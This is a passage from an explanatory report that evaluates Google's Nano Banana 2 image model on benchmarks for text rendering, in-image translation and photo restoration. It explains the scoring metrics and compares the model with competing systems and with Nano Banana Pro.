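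Developers can also improve a score by building the checklist into image generation. A system that He and colleagues built around a small open model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, has a language model check the picture against them, and rewrites the prompt if anything is missing, for up to five attempts. This raised the small model's GenEval2 score from 31.0 to 63.5, above that of Nano Banana 2. The technique is useful for getting what a prompt asks for, but the comparison is between a system that can check and retry its work and a single picture from Google's model.

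### Why voters and judges can disagree

Human voters preferred Nano Banana 2's text-to-image results to Pro's, but BizGenEval favored Pro. Both results can be correct. Suppose Nano Banana 2 makes an attractive slide about the elephant toothpaste experiment but wrongly lists yeast as the faster catalyst, while Pro makes a plainer slide with the right answer. Most voters would not know the chemistry and would choose Nano Banana 2's slide. Pro's would score higher on the checklist, which includes a question about the catalyst but none about how impressive the foam looks.

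The prompts also differ. The portraits and abstract art that people request on voting sites have few details that can be definitely wrong, whereas BizGenEval's design prompts run from about 200 to 1,400 tokens and specify dozens of details.

Public votes and AI-judged benchmarks can give very different results, as OpenAI's models show. GPT Image 1.5 was almost level with Nano Banana 2 in public text-to-image votes, but made at least twice as many mistakes on BizGenEval's hard questions. GPT Image 2 beat Nano Banana 2 by a record margin on Arena, but scored 50.3 on GenExam's mathematics problems under the strict rule, six points below Nano Banana 2.

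Chen and colleagues treat two widely used older automatic benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, as supplementary evidence only, because the benchmarks' rankings can differ greatly from people's preferences and many models now score close to the maximum. Scores on BizGenEval's easy questions are also close to the maximum, at 92.5 for Nano Banana 2 and 93.7 for Pro. The two models may be interchangeable for a simple poster, but the hard questions are more relevant for a chart that has to be right, and on those Pro scores 73.0 and Nano Banana 2 scores 60.2. Even Pro's charts need checking before anyone relies on them.

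## Experiments on text rendering and in-image translation

Google said Nano Banana 2 could write accurate text in images and translate it. Two tests of its writing had almost opposite results, largely because they measured different kinds of mistakes. For translation, there is more evidence about how well the model draws the translated words than about how well it translates them.

### Why image models misspell words

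Small errors usually matter more in text than in other parts of an image. A slightly misshapen leaf is still a leaf, but *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of text-heavy images, points out that one wrong character can change a price or a telephone number. Google hasn't disclosed how Nano Banana 2 produces its pixels, so the usual explanations for misspelling may only partly apply to it.

One cause is that a language model may receive "bakery" as one or two tokens instead of six letters, so it has to learn the spelling indirectly. Another is that many image models work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end, which can blur or distort thin strokes.

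Small type makes both problems worse. The hardest English prompts in *UltraText Bench* require about 2,400 characters on average. If that text filled a 1K image from edge to edge, each character would get a square about 21 pixels wide, and margins and pictures would leave even less room. Google warns that small letters are often blurry in 1K images.

Long passages are hard even when the letters are large. Suppose a model draws each character correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would get a 22-character sign completely right about 80% of the time, but a 500-character menu less than 1% of the time. Even at 99.9% per character, about 40% of the menus would contain a mistake.

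Other scripts add their own difficulties. The Chinese character 餐, part of the word for restaurant, has 16 strokes in the space of one letter. Arabic runs from right to left, and its letters change shape depending on their neighbors. Hindi and Bengali attach vowel signs to consonants and merge some consonants. In Vietnamese, a dot under one letter distinguishes *mẹ* (mother) from *me* (tamarind). This example comes from *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026), which tests text editing in 12 languages.

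Developers have several ways to improve spelling. Some systems give the image model a template of the letters to follow, or have a language model plan where each line goes. *HiDream-O1-Image* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that works directly on pixels to avoid compression losses. During training, the team also rewarded the model when text-reading software could recover the right words from its pictures. Google hasn't said whether it used any of these methods for Nano Banana 2.

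### Measuring the mistakes on a sign

To score the text in a picture, a program first reads it and then compares it with the text in the prompt. Three measures are common:

- precision = correct characters ÷ all characters drawn
- recall = correct characters ÷ all characters requested
- edit distance = the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other

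Suppose a user asks for a bakery sign with the words "FRESH BREAD", and the model draws "FRESH BROD". Without spaces, the requested text has ten letters and the drawn text has nine. Eight of the drawn letters are correct, so precision is 8/9, or 0.89, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80. The edit distance is two, because fixing the sign takes one replacement (O to E) and one insertion (A). Edit similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text, which here is 1 − 2/10, or 0.80.

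If the model also adds "UNTIL 10 PM" underneath without being asked, recall stays at 0.80 because the sign has the same eight correct letters. But the model has now drawn 18 characters, so precision falls to 0.44 and edit similarity to 0.39. Most of the drop in these scores comes from the extra words, even though they are spelled correctly.

The program that reads the picture can make mistakes too. Ordinary optical character recognition (OCR) may misread decorative lettering or split one line into two. A language model that can process images may instead correct a misspelling in the picture, reading "BROD" as "BREAD" because the correct word is more likely.

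### Too many words in WeGenBench

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and model settings on 2,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, for pictures with text. The prompts cover ten kinds of picture, including posters, product advertisements, app screens and certificates. Most request only a little text, and the average is about 22 characters in either language.

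The team, from the Chinese technology company Tencent and two universities, read the text in the pictures with OCR and TextPecker, an image-reading model trained to report misspellings instead of silently correcting them. Nano Banana 2 returned pictures for 1,984 of the prompts. Liang and colleagues excluded the other 16 from its score, attributing such missing images to safety and copyright filters.

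| Measure | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2 | Seedream 4.5 | GLM-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (TextPecker) | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recall (TextPecker) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Precision (OCR) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Recall (OCR) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Edit similarity | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Share of requested phrases drawn perfectly | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

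Nano Banana 2 had the lowest precision and edit similarity of all 18. The two reading methods gave closely matching results, so a quirk of one program is unlikely to explain the low scores.

Misspelling can't explain it either, because drawing a wrong letter in place of a right one lowers both precision and recall. At a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.82, a prompt for 100 characters would produce about 190, of which 82 would be correct. Even if wrong characters replaced all 18 missing ones, about 90 would be left over. The calculation is approximate because these are averages over many pictures, but most of the errors must be additional text.

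The share of phrases drawn perfectly supports the same conclusion, because this measure ignores anything extra. Nano Banana 2 scored 0.55, close to the best score of 0.59. All these scores are probably too low, since a phrase fails if OCR splits it in the wrong place.

In a note to their results, Liang and colleagues suggest automatic prompt expansion as a cause of the extra text. Some services expand a short prompt into a more detailed one, which may call for text that the user never mentioned. The researchers name Nano Banana 2 among the models where this is common, but they didn't measure how much of its extra text came from expanded prompts.

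They tested ERNIE-Image-Turbo, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, with and without prompt expansion. Its precision was 0.61 with expansion and 0.71 without, while recall stayed at 0.86 and the share of perfect phrases didn't change. In one example, the user wanted a handwritten letter of commendation on a clipboard, and the version with prompt expansion invented the whole body of the letter. Something similar in Nano Banana 2 would produce the pattern in its scores. Google hasn't disclosed whether the model expands prompts, but its thinking stage could have the same effect.

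Unrequested text in the background is therefore the most likely explanation for the low precision. Nano Banana 2 also had lower recall than 12 of the other 17 models and settings, which means it left out or misspelled more of the requested text than they did.

The model seems to do better on harder kinds of lettering than on text pictures overall. Liang and colleagues averaged two of their text measures, and the model scored 0.61 for handwriting, 0.61 for complex layouts, and 0.59 for both artistic lettering and pictures that mix Chinese and English. They describe it as struggling with complex layouts, but its score there is higher than its average of about 0.44 for all text pictures. Prompts for complex layouts may request more text, which would leave less room for the model to add its own. Seedream 4.5 did much better, scoring at least 0.82 in all four categories.

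The paper gives no separate English and Chinese scores for Nano Banana 2. Most of the models did slightly better with Chinese text, which the researchers attribute to shorter text and more standard layouts in the Chinese prompts. English app screens were hard for every model.

Whether extra text matters depends on the picture. A user who asks for a busy street with a sign reading "FRESH BREAD" may be glad to see names on the other shops, but an invented dose on a medicine label could be dangerous.

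### Full pages in UltraText Bench

The results of *UltraText Bench* seem to contradict those of WeGenBench. Nano Banana 2 came second of 24 models and settings, with 97.0 out of 100, behind GPT Image 2 with 99.4. Seedream 5.0 Pro was third with 91.5.

This test has 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, for images of menus, invoices, newspapers, product packaging and the like. Each prompt gives the exact text for four to twelve areas of the picture. One asks for a bakery with a shop name, a slogan, a chalkboard menu and a small brass plate showing the opening hours. The researchers planned four pictures per prompt, or 1,728 for each model.

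Nano Banana 2 did almost as well on the longest texts as on the shortest. Its English score fell from 98.8 on the easiest level, with about 490 characters per picture, to 96.8 on the hardest, while Seedream 5.0 Pro's fell from 97.7 to 75.4. In Chinese, Nano Banana 2 scored between 95.5 and 97.1 at all three levels. OpenAI's older GPT Image 1.5 scored 77.2 on the hardest English prompts but 18.2 on the hardest Chinese ones.

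The prompts explain much of the conflict with WeGenBench. A picture that must fit 2,400 requested characters has little room for unrequested text, while a detailed scene with 22 has plenty. The scoring also differs. *UltraText Bench* uses the judge model from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Bench, which receives the full list of requested text and rates the picture for accuracy, completeness, readability, position, layout and fit with the scene, but has no specific rating for unrequested text.

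The judge rates its overall impression of an image and doesn't count letters, so a score of 97 doesn't mean that 97% of the characters are correct. It gave the highest possible ratings to a picture of computer code with damaged small characters, and zero for accuracy and completeness to a chat screen where some of the requested text was plainly visible. Ten people helped check the ratings, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge.

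The ranking is still good evidence that Nano Banana 2 handles dense text much better than most models. A lenient judge might score every model too high, but that wouldn't easily explain Nano Banana 2's 21-point lead over Seedream on the longest English texts. However, a restaurant can't use the ranking to determine whether every price on a particular menu is right.

### The uncertain "Nano Banana 2.0" scores

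Two widely used text benchmarks are less informative because it is unclear which Google model the published scores describe. LongText-Bench uses prompts with 30 to 50 English words or at least 60 Chinese characters, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). An image-reading model transcribes each picture, and the score measures how closely the transcript matches the requested text.

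Cai and colleagues list scores for "Nano Banana 2.0" of 0.980 in English and 0.965 in Chinese, compared with 0.960 and 0.961 for GPT Image 2. For the model, they cite a Google page dated 2025, before Nano Banana 2 came out, so the scores may belong to Nano Banana Pro. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) gives similar scores of 0.981 and 0.949, but these come from earlier reports. Other papers do use "Nano Banana 2.0" to mean Nano Banana 2, as Chen and colleagues did when they reprinted Alibaba's scores.

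Even a reliable score would be of little use, since many models now score above 0.95. *Boogu-Image-0.1* also reports that the faster version of its model scored well despite visible flaws in dense text, because the benchmark mainly tests accuracy on shorter passages.

The second benchmark, CVTG-2K, has 2,000 English prompts for pictures such as advertisements, memes and street views, with two to five separate pieces of text in each. Cai and colleagues report that "Nano Banana 2.0" drew 78.75% of the words correctly, compared with 90.03% for GPT Image 2 and 91.28% for their own model. The Google model did better with four pieces of text (80.7%) than with two (74.7%), although *Visual Generation in the New Era* reports that accuracy normally falls as the number of pieces grows. If this score belongs to Nano Banana 2, it counts against the model on short text, but doubt about which model was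 tested makes it weaker evidence than WeGenBench or UltraText Bench.

Results on LongText-Bench also show that rewriting a prompt can damage the requested text. A small open model's English score fell from 0.912 to 0.571, and its Chinese score from 0.932 to 0.495, when He and colleagues had a language model improve its prompts. The rewriting often failed to preserve the exact words. A version with special instructions for text reached 0.952 in English. Users who have another chatbot polish their prompts may want to check that the wording meant for the picture is unchanged.

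### The steps in translating a picture

To translate the text in a picture, a model has to read the original words, translate them, fit the translation into the space, and draw it in the right style without changing the rest of the picture. If a model got each of these four steps right 95% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, about 81% of the finished pictures would be right.

Suppose the wildlife sign in Google's English-to-Hindi example reads "Please do not feed the deer". The model can read the sign easily because it has just drawn it. A good translation is "कृपया हिरणों को खाना न दें". The model then has to fit the Hindi text onto a small board, perhaps on two lines, and make it match the wood and the lighting.

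A text can score high even when a mistake reverses its meaning. If the model leaves out the short word न ("not"), the sign becomes a request to feed the deer. With vowel signs counted separately, 20 of the 21 characters would still be correct, so precision would be perfect and recall would be 0.95.

Global Ad Localizer, Google's demonstration app for translating advertisements, has a harder task because it changes the pictures as well as the words. The model has to read text it may not have generated, work out which lines belong together and recognize what should stay the same, such as a brand name. It may have to rewrite a slogan around a new idea instead of translating it literally. Accidental changes are also harder to spot, because a different street or family in the picture could be a mistake or part of the adaptation.

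Both demonstrations show what the model can do, but Google published no error rates with them.

### Reading and translating in VISTA-Bench

*VISTA-Bench* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the first two steps, using 2,228 images in 22 languages. The images include menus, road signs, product labels and public notices. Each model receives an image and returns a translation as plain text, so the test doesn't cover fitting or redrawing. The researchers, who work at Tencent, didn't test any Nano Banana model.

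Each picture has its own list of required meanings, acceptable wordings and forbidden errors. A judge model checks the translation against this list, which is a better safeguard than counting characters. A translation with two of three required points earns two-thirds of the credit for that item, but a forbidden error reduces the credit to zero. For the deer sign, a forbidden error might be wording that invites people to feed the animals.

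OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest for translation quality among the models that worked from pictures, with 77.6 out of 100. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came third with 74.2. Nano Banana 2 builds on the older Gemini 3 Flash, so this score is only a rough guide to how well Nano Banana 2 might translate. The results show that recent language models still make important translation mistakes even when they don't have to redraw the picture.

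Part of the difficulty is working out which words belong together. Lv and colleagues used another OpenAI model to extract and group the text, then had people check the results. In ten widely used languages, the checkers had to correct something in an average of 42.7% of the images. On product images, one translation model that received text already grouped by people scored 78.0, beating all the models that worked from the images, the best of which scored 76.1. Difficulty also varied with the source language, and Burmese was the hardest for all six models whose language results the researchers compared.

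### Drawing the new words in MULTITEXTEDIT

The evidence for Nano Banana 2 is strongest on the last two steps. *MULTITEXTEDIT* uses 300 poster designs, each in 12 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Dutch, English, Hebrew, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Vietnamese and Yoruba. The instructions are always in English and supply any new words in the target language, so the model doesn't have to translate. One instruction is to change the Chinese word 时尚 (fashion) to 风格 (style).

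A judge model compares each result with the original poster and a version that a person edited. It gives up to five points for each of five qualities. For script fidelity, it first picks out the edited words and then checks only their characters, accents and writing direction, so that other text on the poster doesn't distract it. Nano Banana 2 came first of the 12 models and settings:

| Score out of 5 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 1.5 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 |
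|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 3.77 | 3.11 | 2.90 |
| Text accuracy | 4.69 | 4.07 | 3.52 |
| Script fidelity | 4.79 | 4.50 | 3.51 |
| Blending in | 3.63 | 3.46 | 2.99 |
| Leaving the rest unchanged | 3.15 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| **Average, English** | 4.10 | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| **Average, other languages** | 4.00 | 3.53 | 3.16 |

Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 1.5 scored almost the same in English. Google's lead came from the other 11 languages, where its model's score fell by an average of 0.1 points and OpenAI's by 0.5. This is a substantial advantage for someone adapting a poster for several countries.

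The average could still hide a serious weakness in one language. If Nano Banana 2 matched its English score in ten of the languages but lost 1.1 points in the eleventh, its average loss would still be 0.1. The paper breaks down the results by language only for all 12 models combined. Hebrew (a loss of 0.86 points), Arabic (0.78) and Bengali (0.70) were the hardest, while the loss was only about 0.18 each for Dutch and Spanish. These figures show which languages need the most careful checking, but not how Nano Banana 2 did in any of them. The test doesn't include Hindi, the language of Google's example.

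The model's lowest score was for leaving the rest of the poster unchanged. No model did well on this measure, and the best scored 3.43. But in a separate comparison of the pixels outside the edited area, Nano Banana 2 changed the background less than any other model. The results may differ because the judge detected small changes to other lettering that barely affect an average over all the pixels.

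The judge's scores deserve some trust because they agreed fairly well with those of native speakers, who rated 240 of the edited pictures, 20 in each language (weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.76). But the test may be easier than everyday work, because the researchers used each company's highest-quality settings and the pictures were clean digital posters instead of photographs of worn signs. Only 85 of the 300 edits insert or replace words. The others delete, move, resize or restyle existing text, so a high average comes mainly from edits that don't require writing new words.

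*MULTITEXTEDIT* didn't test Nano Banana Pro. *LoGAN* (2026), a paper on adapting film titles for other languages, compared Pro and the first Nano Banana with its own specialized system. The task is to redraw a title in another script while keeping the font, color and texture of the original lettering. Pro was much better than the first Nano Banana at drawing text in the new languages, but the specialized system beat both, so a film studio with a distinctive title design may still want a dedicated tool or a designer.

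### Where Google's promise holds

The promise of accurate, legible text is broadly justified for greeting cards, party invitations and most posters, especially in English and Chinese. The user knows what the text should be, there is usually little of it, and mistakes are easy to see and correct. Marketing mockups are also a good use, since invented text on a background sign does little harm there.

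The model can produce menus, timetables and price lists, preferably at 2K, but users need to proofread them character by character against the original. Users can also ask for no other text in the picture, but this may not always work. Liang and colleagues found that even the best models had trouble with instructions about what to leave out.

The model's text is not reliable enough for medicine labels, safety signs or legal notices, where one invented or missing word could cause harm. It is safer to generate the image without text and add the words in a design program.

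The evidence supports a more limited use of Nano Banana 2 for translation than Google's demonstrations suggest. A company can have a person or a language model translate its advertisement, have a native speaker check the wording, and then give Nano Banana 2 the exact text to draw, which is the part of the job it did best in MULTITEXTEDIT. The native speaker should also check the finished image, because Nano Banana 2 may have changed a correct translation while drawing it.

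Nano Banana 2 is harder to compare with Pro, the more expensive model, because neither WeGenBench nor UltraText Bench included Pro. On BizGenEval's text prompts, Pro scored three points higher on the hard questions. Each mistake in a set of ten questions lowers that score by 20 points, so Pro's lead amounts to about 1.5 fewer mistakes per hundred questions. A buyer who plans to proofread anyway has little reason to pay for Pro for better spelling alone.

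## Experiments on photo restoration

Photo restoration means recovering a clean picture from one damaged by age, rough handling or a poor camera. The damage may be scratches, stains, blur, noise (random specks), or the blocky patches left by heavy file compression. With Nano Banana 2, the user uploads the photograph and asks for a repair, as with any other edit. Unlike an edit that changes the scene, such as turning a sofa green, a restoration has a right answer, which is how the scene actually looked. Fidelity is how closely the restored picture matches what the original showed, and it can conflict with making the picture look good.

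### Why a restored photo contains invented detail

Vijendran, Chen and Shum (2026), in *MDTD-ArtIR*, created test pictures by laying semi-transparent textures, such as cracks and stains, over clean artworks. If black is 0 and white is 1, the brightness of each damaged pixel is:

damaged = opacity + (1 − opacity) × original

A white stain with an opacity of 0.5 over an original brightness of 0.4 gives a brightness of 0.7. A program given the opacity could work backward to 0.4. However, a stain with an opacity of 0.25 over an original brightness of 0.6 also gives 0.7, so a program can't determine the original brightness from the damaged pixel alone. At an opacity of 1, the pixel is white whatever was underneath, and no calculation can recover the original.

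The program has to estimate missing detail from the rest of the picture and from its training images. Half a shirt collar is a good guide to the other half. A face only 20 pixels wide is much harder to restore, because many different faces would look the same at that size.

Older restoration programs were trained to minimize their average error. When a damaged photo could show many different faces, the guess with the lowest average error is a blend of them all, which looks smooth and blurry. A generative model draws one plausible face in sharp detail, which looks better but may be someone else's face. *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including the first Nano Banana, and found that most still produced too little detail, but that the newer generative models could also produce too much.

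### Measuring a restoration

Researchers can measure fidelity directly by damaging a good photograph, restoring it and comparing the result with the original. Three measures are common.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the pictures pixel by pixel. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the formula is:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ average squared error)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and higher is better. A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical error of about 25 brightness levels per pixel, and a PSNR of 30 to about 8.

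SSIM (structural similarity) compares small patches of the two pictures. It multiplies scores for how well their brightness, contrast and pattern match, and the result is 1 when the pictures are identical. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both pictures through a neural network and compares the features the network detects, such as edges and textures. A lower LPIPS means the pictures are more alike.

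A real photograph from 1920 usually has no undamaged copy to compare against, so researchers also use measures that score appearance alone. MUSIQ and MANIQA are neural networks trained on people's ratings of pictures. CLIP-IQA uses a model that matches pictures with words to measure whether a picture fits a description such as "good photo" better than "bad photo". MUSIQ scores run from 0 to 100 and the other two from 0 to 1, and higher is better for all three. None of them can detect that a sharp, natural-looking face belongs to the wrong person.

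The three measures also don't match people's judgments of appearance very well. When Yin and colleagues compared them with ratings by 56 people, the rank correlations were only 0.36 to 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. For old photographs, *LL-Bench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of only −0.03 to 0.18 with experts' preferences, which makes the measures almost useless for that purpose.

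### Nano Banana 2 against four specialist models

In *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (April 2026), Sun, Yin and Dong tested Google's model on pictures from Yin and colleagues' collection, which has 147 good photographs with artificial damage and 207 pictures with real damage. They selected 13 kinds of scene: aerial views, animal fur, architecture, cartoons, large, medium and small faces, crowds, text, hands and feet, trees, hand-drawn pictures, and fabric. They also selected seven kinds of damage: defocus blur, motion blur, digital zoom, old film, surveillance footage, old black-and-white photographs, and old color photographs. Every picture was 1,024 pixels on each side.

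The four competitors were models built for restoration. Like Nano Banana 2, they are generative and invent detail. The study doesn't compare Nano Banana 2 with older restoration programs, which invent less.

| Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | MANIQA | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 22.54 | 0.649 | 0.222 | 68.8 | 0.394 | 0.676 |
| PiSA-SR | 22.74 | 0.633 | 0.237 | 71.3 | 0.468 | 0.681 |
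| TSD-SR | 21.44 | 0.599 | 0.232 | 72.1 | 0.479 | 0.708 |
| DiffBIR | 21.86 | 0.602 | 0.273 | 70.0 | 0.478 | 0.685 |
| HYPIR | 21.31 | 0.622 | 0.240 | 67.1 | 0.407 | 0.582 |

Nano Banana 2 led on SSIM and LPIPS and came a close second to PiSA-SR on PSNR. Their PSNR scores correspond to typical errors of 19.0 brightness levels for Nano Banana 2 and 18.6 for PiSA-SR. Nano Banana 2 came fourth on two of the three measures of appearance and last on the other.

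These scores suggest a faithful model whose pictures look a little plain. However, when Sun and colleagues inspected the pictures, they found that Nano Banana 2's were sharper and richer than the specialists' but strayed further from the input in color and fine detail.

The results for small faces help explain how both can be true. Nano Banana 2 did best there on all three fidelity measures, with a PSNR of 23.8 against the runner-up's 22.5. But the score mostly reflects the walls, clothes and sky rather than the face, which is what the family cares about. A face of 40 by 40 pixels fills only 0.15% of a picture this size. If the model drew a stranger's face there, with an error of 50 brightness levels at every pixel, the PSNR of an otherwise unchanged result would fall by only about 0.06.

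The fidelity scores also don't cover some of the damage people most want to repair. For motion blur, old film and surveillance footage, the researchers had no undamaged originals to compare against, so they could report only the measures of appearance. The model's lead on SSIM therefore doesn't show how accurately it restores real old film. On old film, Nano Banana 2 came second on CLIP-IQA, third on MUSIQ and fourth on MANIQA, but these scores don't measure whether the details are right.

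### How much the prompt matters

Before the main comparison, the team tried 12 prompts on 35 pictures. Six prompts were short (26 to 30 words) and six were long (34 to 47 words). Half of each group included an instruction to preserve the original content, such as people's identities.

| Prompts (three in each group) | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 22.52 | 0.662 | 0.228 | 69.3 |
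| Short, preserve the original | 23.15 | 0.669 | 0.216 | 67.3 |
| Long | 22.95 | 0.668 | 0.222 | 69.4 |
| Long, preserve the original | 22.86 | 0.666 | 0.221 | 68.0 |

Sun and colleagues found that long prompts did better on average than short ones on all six measures, but the differences were tiny. The long prompts' advantage in PSNR was 0.07, or about 0.15 brightness levels per pixel, while prompts within a single group differed by as much as 1.02. The paper's test statistics suggest that only 21 of the 35 pictures had an undamaged original, which is a small sample for detecting such a slight effect. These results give users no reason to lengthen their prompts.

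The instruction to preserve the original raised the average PSNR of the short prompts by 0.64 but slightly lowered that of the long ones. Its clearest benefit was preventing serious alterations, such as an added object or a badly distorted shape. These appeared in 12 of the 210 pictures produced without the instruction (5.7%) and 3 of the 210 produced with it (1.4%). Because every prompt used the same 35 originals, a few difficult ones may account for most of the cases. Adding the instruction takes no effort, so even a rough estimate of its benefit justifies including it.

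The conflict between appearance and fidelity was especially clear with one short prompt, which scored best of the 12 prompts on all three measures of appearance and worst on all three measures of fidelity. It asked for a clean, detailed photograph with better sharpness and colors and clear facial features, but didn't mention preserving anything.

The team planned to use the prompt that had performed best overall for the main comparison, and it used LF3, a long prompt with an instruction to preserve the original. But LF3 had the second-lowest PSNR of the 12 prompts, at 22.27, and unremarkable scores for appearance. The best prompt for fidelity, a short one, reached 23.36. If that 1.1 difference held across the full set of pictures, Nano Banana 2 would have beaten PiSA-SR on PSNR as well. The published comparison may therefore understate the model's fidelity, at least as measured by PSNR.

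### Running the same request again

The team also ran four of the prompts three times on each picture and used a Friedman test to check whether one run tended to score higher than the others across the whole set. Only two of the 24 tests found a significant difference, and chance would produce about one.

The test can't establish that the model is generally stable, although Sun and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that it is. The runs are interchangeable, so no run should score better than another on average. The model could paint a coat blue in one run, green in the next and brown in the third, and the test would still find no difference as long as no run had consistently higher scores. The paper's examples show colors, sizes and shapes changing between runs on difficult pictures.

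Someone restoring a photograph can use this variation to spot unreliable details. If a brooch is round in one version and square in another, the model is guessing its shape. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence that a detail is correct, because the model may make the same wrong guess every time.

### Extra people, changed colors and too much hair

The researchers sorted the model's failures into three types. One is a change of color or tone, such as a different hue, stronger colors, or color added to a black-and-white picture. This can occur even when every object is in the right place. A user can correct an overall tint in an ordinary photo editor, but cannot check the colors added to a black-and-white photograph because the original has none.

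More seriously, Nano Banana 2 invented content, adding flame-like shapes to one picture and an extra person to another. Such errors were most common with small faces, dense crowds and heavy damage.

The third type is excess detail, in which the model exaggerates something that is in the original photo. Hair becomes too dense, fabric has too much texture, or a man gets more facial hair than the damaged photo supports. These changes are easy to miss because people tend to associate sharp detail with accuracy.

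The paper also includes examples where Nano Banana 2 produced a sharper picture with less invented content than the specialists did. In one picture containing text, it recovered actors' names correctly with the long prompts but made obvious errors with the short ones.

### What the raters rewarded

Twenty people rated the overall visual quality of the five models' restorations of 20 pictures on a scale of 0 to 5, which gave each model 400 ratings. Nano Banana 2 had the highest average. Like the preference votes on public leaderboards, these ratings mainly show which pictures people like. The participants rarely marked a restoration down for departing from the damaged input.

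Nano Banana 2 scored 2.8 for the picture in which it invented an extra person, which was low but still second among the five models, behind HYPIR at 3.05. It had restored the text in that picture better than its competitors, and the single score covers both the text and the added person. In another example, an aerial view, it scored 4.3 despite visible color changes, while the runners-up scored 3.5.

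Liu and colleagues designed a better test, which covered 2,469 damaged pictures and 16 tasks, including old photo restoration. The prompts asked the models to keep the original elements. The 52 raters, who had backgrounds in photography or computer vision, saw each damaged picture beside all its restored versions. They ranked the versions for quality and separately marked any that contained invented or altered content.

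The first Nano Banana had the lowest rate of such errors among ten large generative models, at 7.9%. Nano Banana Pro therefore had a higher rate, though its restorations were among the best in overall quality. Conventional restoration models averaged about 4%. Nano Banana 2's rate is unknown because the study didn't include it. A rate of several percent for that model would be consistent with the serious alterations that Sun and colleagues counted, but the two studies used different definitions.

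### Nano Banana Pro on 14 repair tasks

More evidence is available about Nano Banana Pro. Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, tested it on 14 tasks and 40 sets of pictures. Low-level vision is the field's name for work on the pixels themselves, such as removing rain or blur. On PSNR, Pro was far behind the best specialist models:

| Task (test set) | PSNR, Nano Banana Pro | PSNR, best specialist |
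|---|---|---|
| Enlarging small pictures (DIV2K-Val) | 20.3 | 24.6 |
| Removing reflections (SIR²) | 21.1 | 28.8 |
| Removing motion blur (GoPro) | 21.4 | 33.3 |
| Removing shadows (SRD) | 20.7 | 35.4 |
| Removing rain (Rain200L) | 26.1 | 41.7 |

Part of the gap comes from how PSNR works. Pro often returned a picture of a different size or added a strip of scenery around the edge. The researchers had to resize its output, and even a slight misalignment lowers the score of a picture that looks fine. Pro also removed noise and haze that were present in the originals, which were supposed to be clean. Many of the specialist models were trained on the same kind of damage as in the test, while Pro had only a written instruction.

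But Pro also made visible errors that misalignment doesn't explain. It turned "GE CANADA" on a sign into "OE CANADA", put blue skies over overcast scenes, and drew a new hand where it had removed a shadow. When it removed motion blur, it gave some pedestrians clear faces that didn't match their own. For reflections, the researchers prompted the model to treat the job as forensic restoration with "Zero tolerance for hallucinations", but Pro still scored almost 8 points below the best specialist.

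Pro did very well on some measures of appearance, with the best NIQE score in all three enlargement tests. Zuo and colleagues concluded that Pro suits casual photography and badly damaged photos, where a convincing picture matters most, but not forensic or scientific work.

Vijendran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Pro's restoration of damaged art. General editing models, including Pro, beat specialist restoration models on the overlaid textures but could change colors, identities and the shape of the picture. They did well when the overlay was fairly transparent and failed more often when it was opaque or easy to confuse with the artwork. As with Nano Banana 2, prompts that stressed preserving detail gave more faithful results.

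Nano Banana 2 may stay closer to the input than Pro does. Pro's PSNR was 3.4 dB lower than DiffBIR's in the enlargement test, while Nano Banana 2's was 0.7 dB higher than DiffBIR's in Sun and colleagues' comparison. But the two studies used different pictures, damage and prompts, and neither tested both Google models.

### One hundred copies of a copy

Restoration often takes several rounds of edits, such as removing scratches, then brightening a face, then correcting the color. *Banana100* (Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues, 2026) examined how a picture changes over many rounds, again mainly with Nano Banana Pro. The researchers asked the model to "Produce an exact replica of the provided image, with no alterations", gave it the result, and repeated this 100 times. They did this five times for each of 12 pictures and also ran other sequences of edits, spending more than $4,000 in total.

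The damage became obvious after about five to ten copies. Noise and a green tint spread across the pictures, and fine texture disappeared. In a grid of cartoon portraits, eyes with four colors soon had only two. Telling the model to remove noise at each step didn't prevent the decay, and neither did keeping all the edits in one conversation.

The automatic measures of appearance mostly failed to detect it. Of the 23 the team tried, 21 sometimes gave a better score to a visibly worse picture, including MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA. One picture's score on BRISQUE, where lower is better, improved from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies, although noise had ruined the picture. This is another reason to give little weight to Nano Banana 2's middling scores on such measures.

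A smaller test covered Nano Banana 2 itself, in a fast setting without reasoning. The team made 20 successive copies of each of the same 12 pictures and repeated the process five times. These copies also decayed, but differently, with wrinkles forming along the outlines of objects. All the starting pictures in both tests came from AI models, so old photographs might decay at a different rate.

It is safer to ask for all the repairs to an old photograph in one request, although Google recommends refining pictures in conversation. If the result is wrong, it is safer to change the prompt and start again from the original scan. Sun and colleagues note that difficult pictures sometimes need several rounds, in which case two or three should do much less harm than ten.

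### Family photos, archives and surveillance

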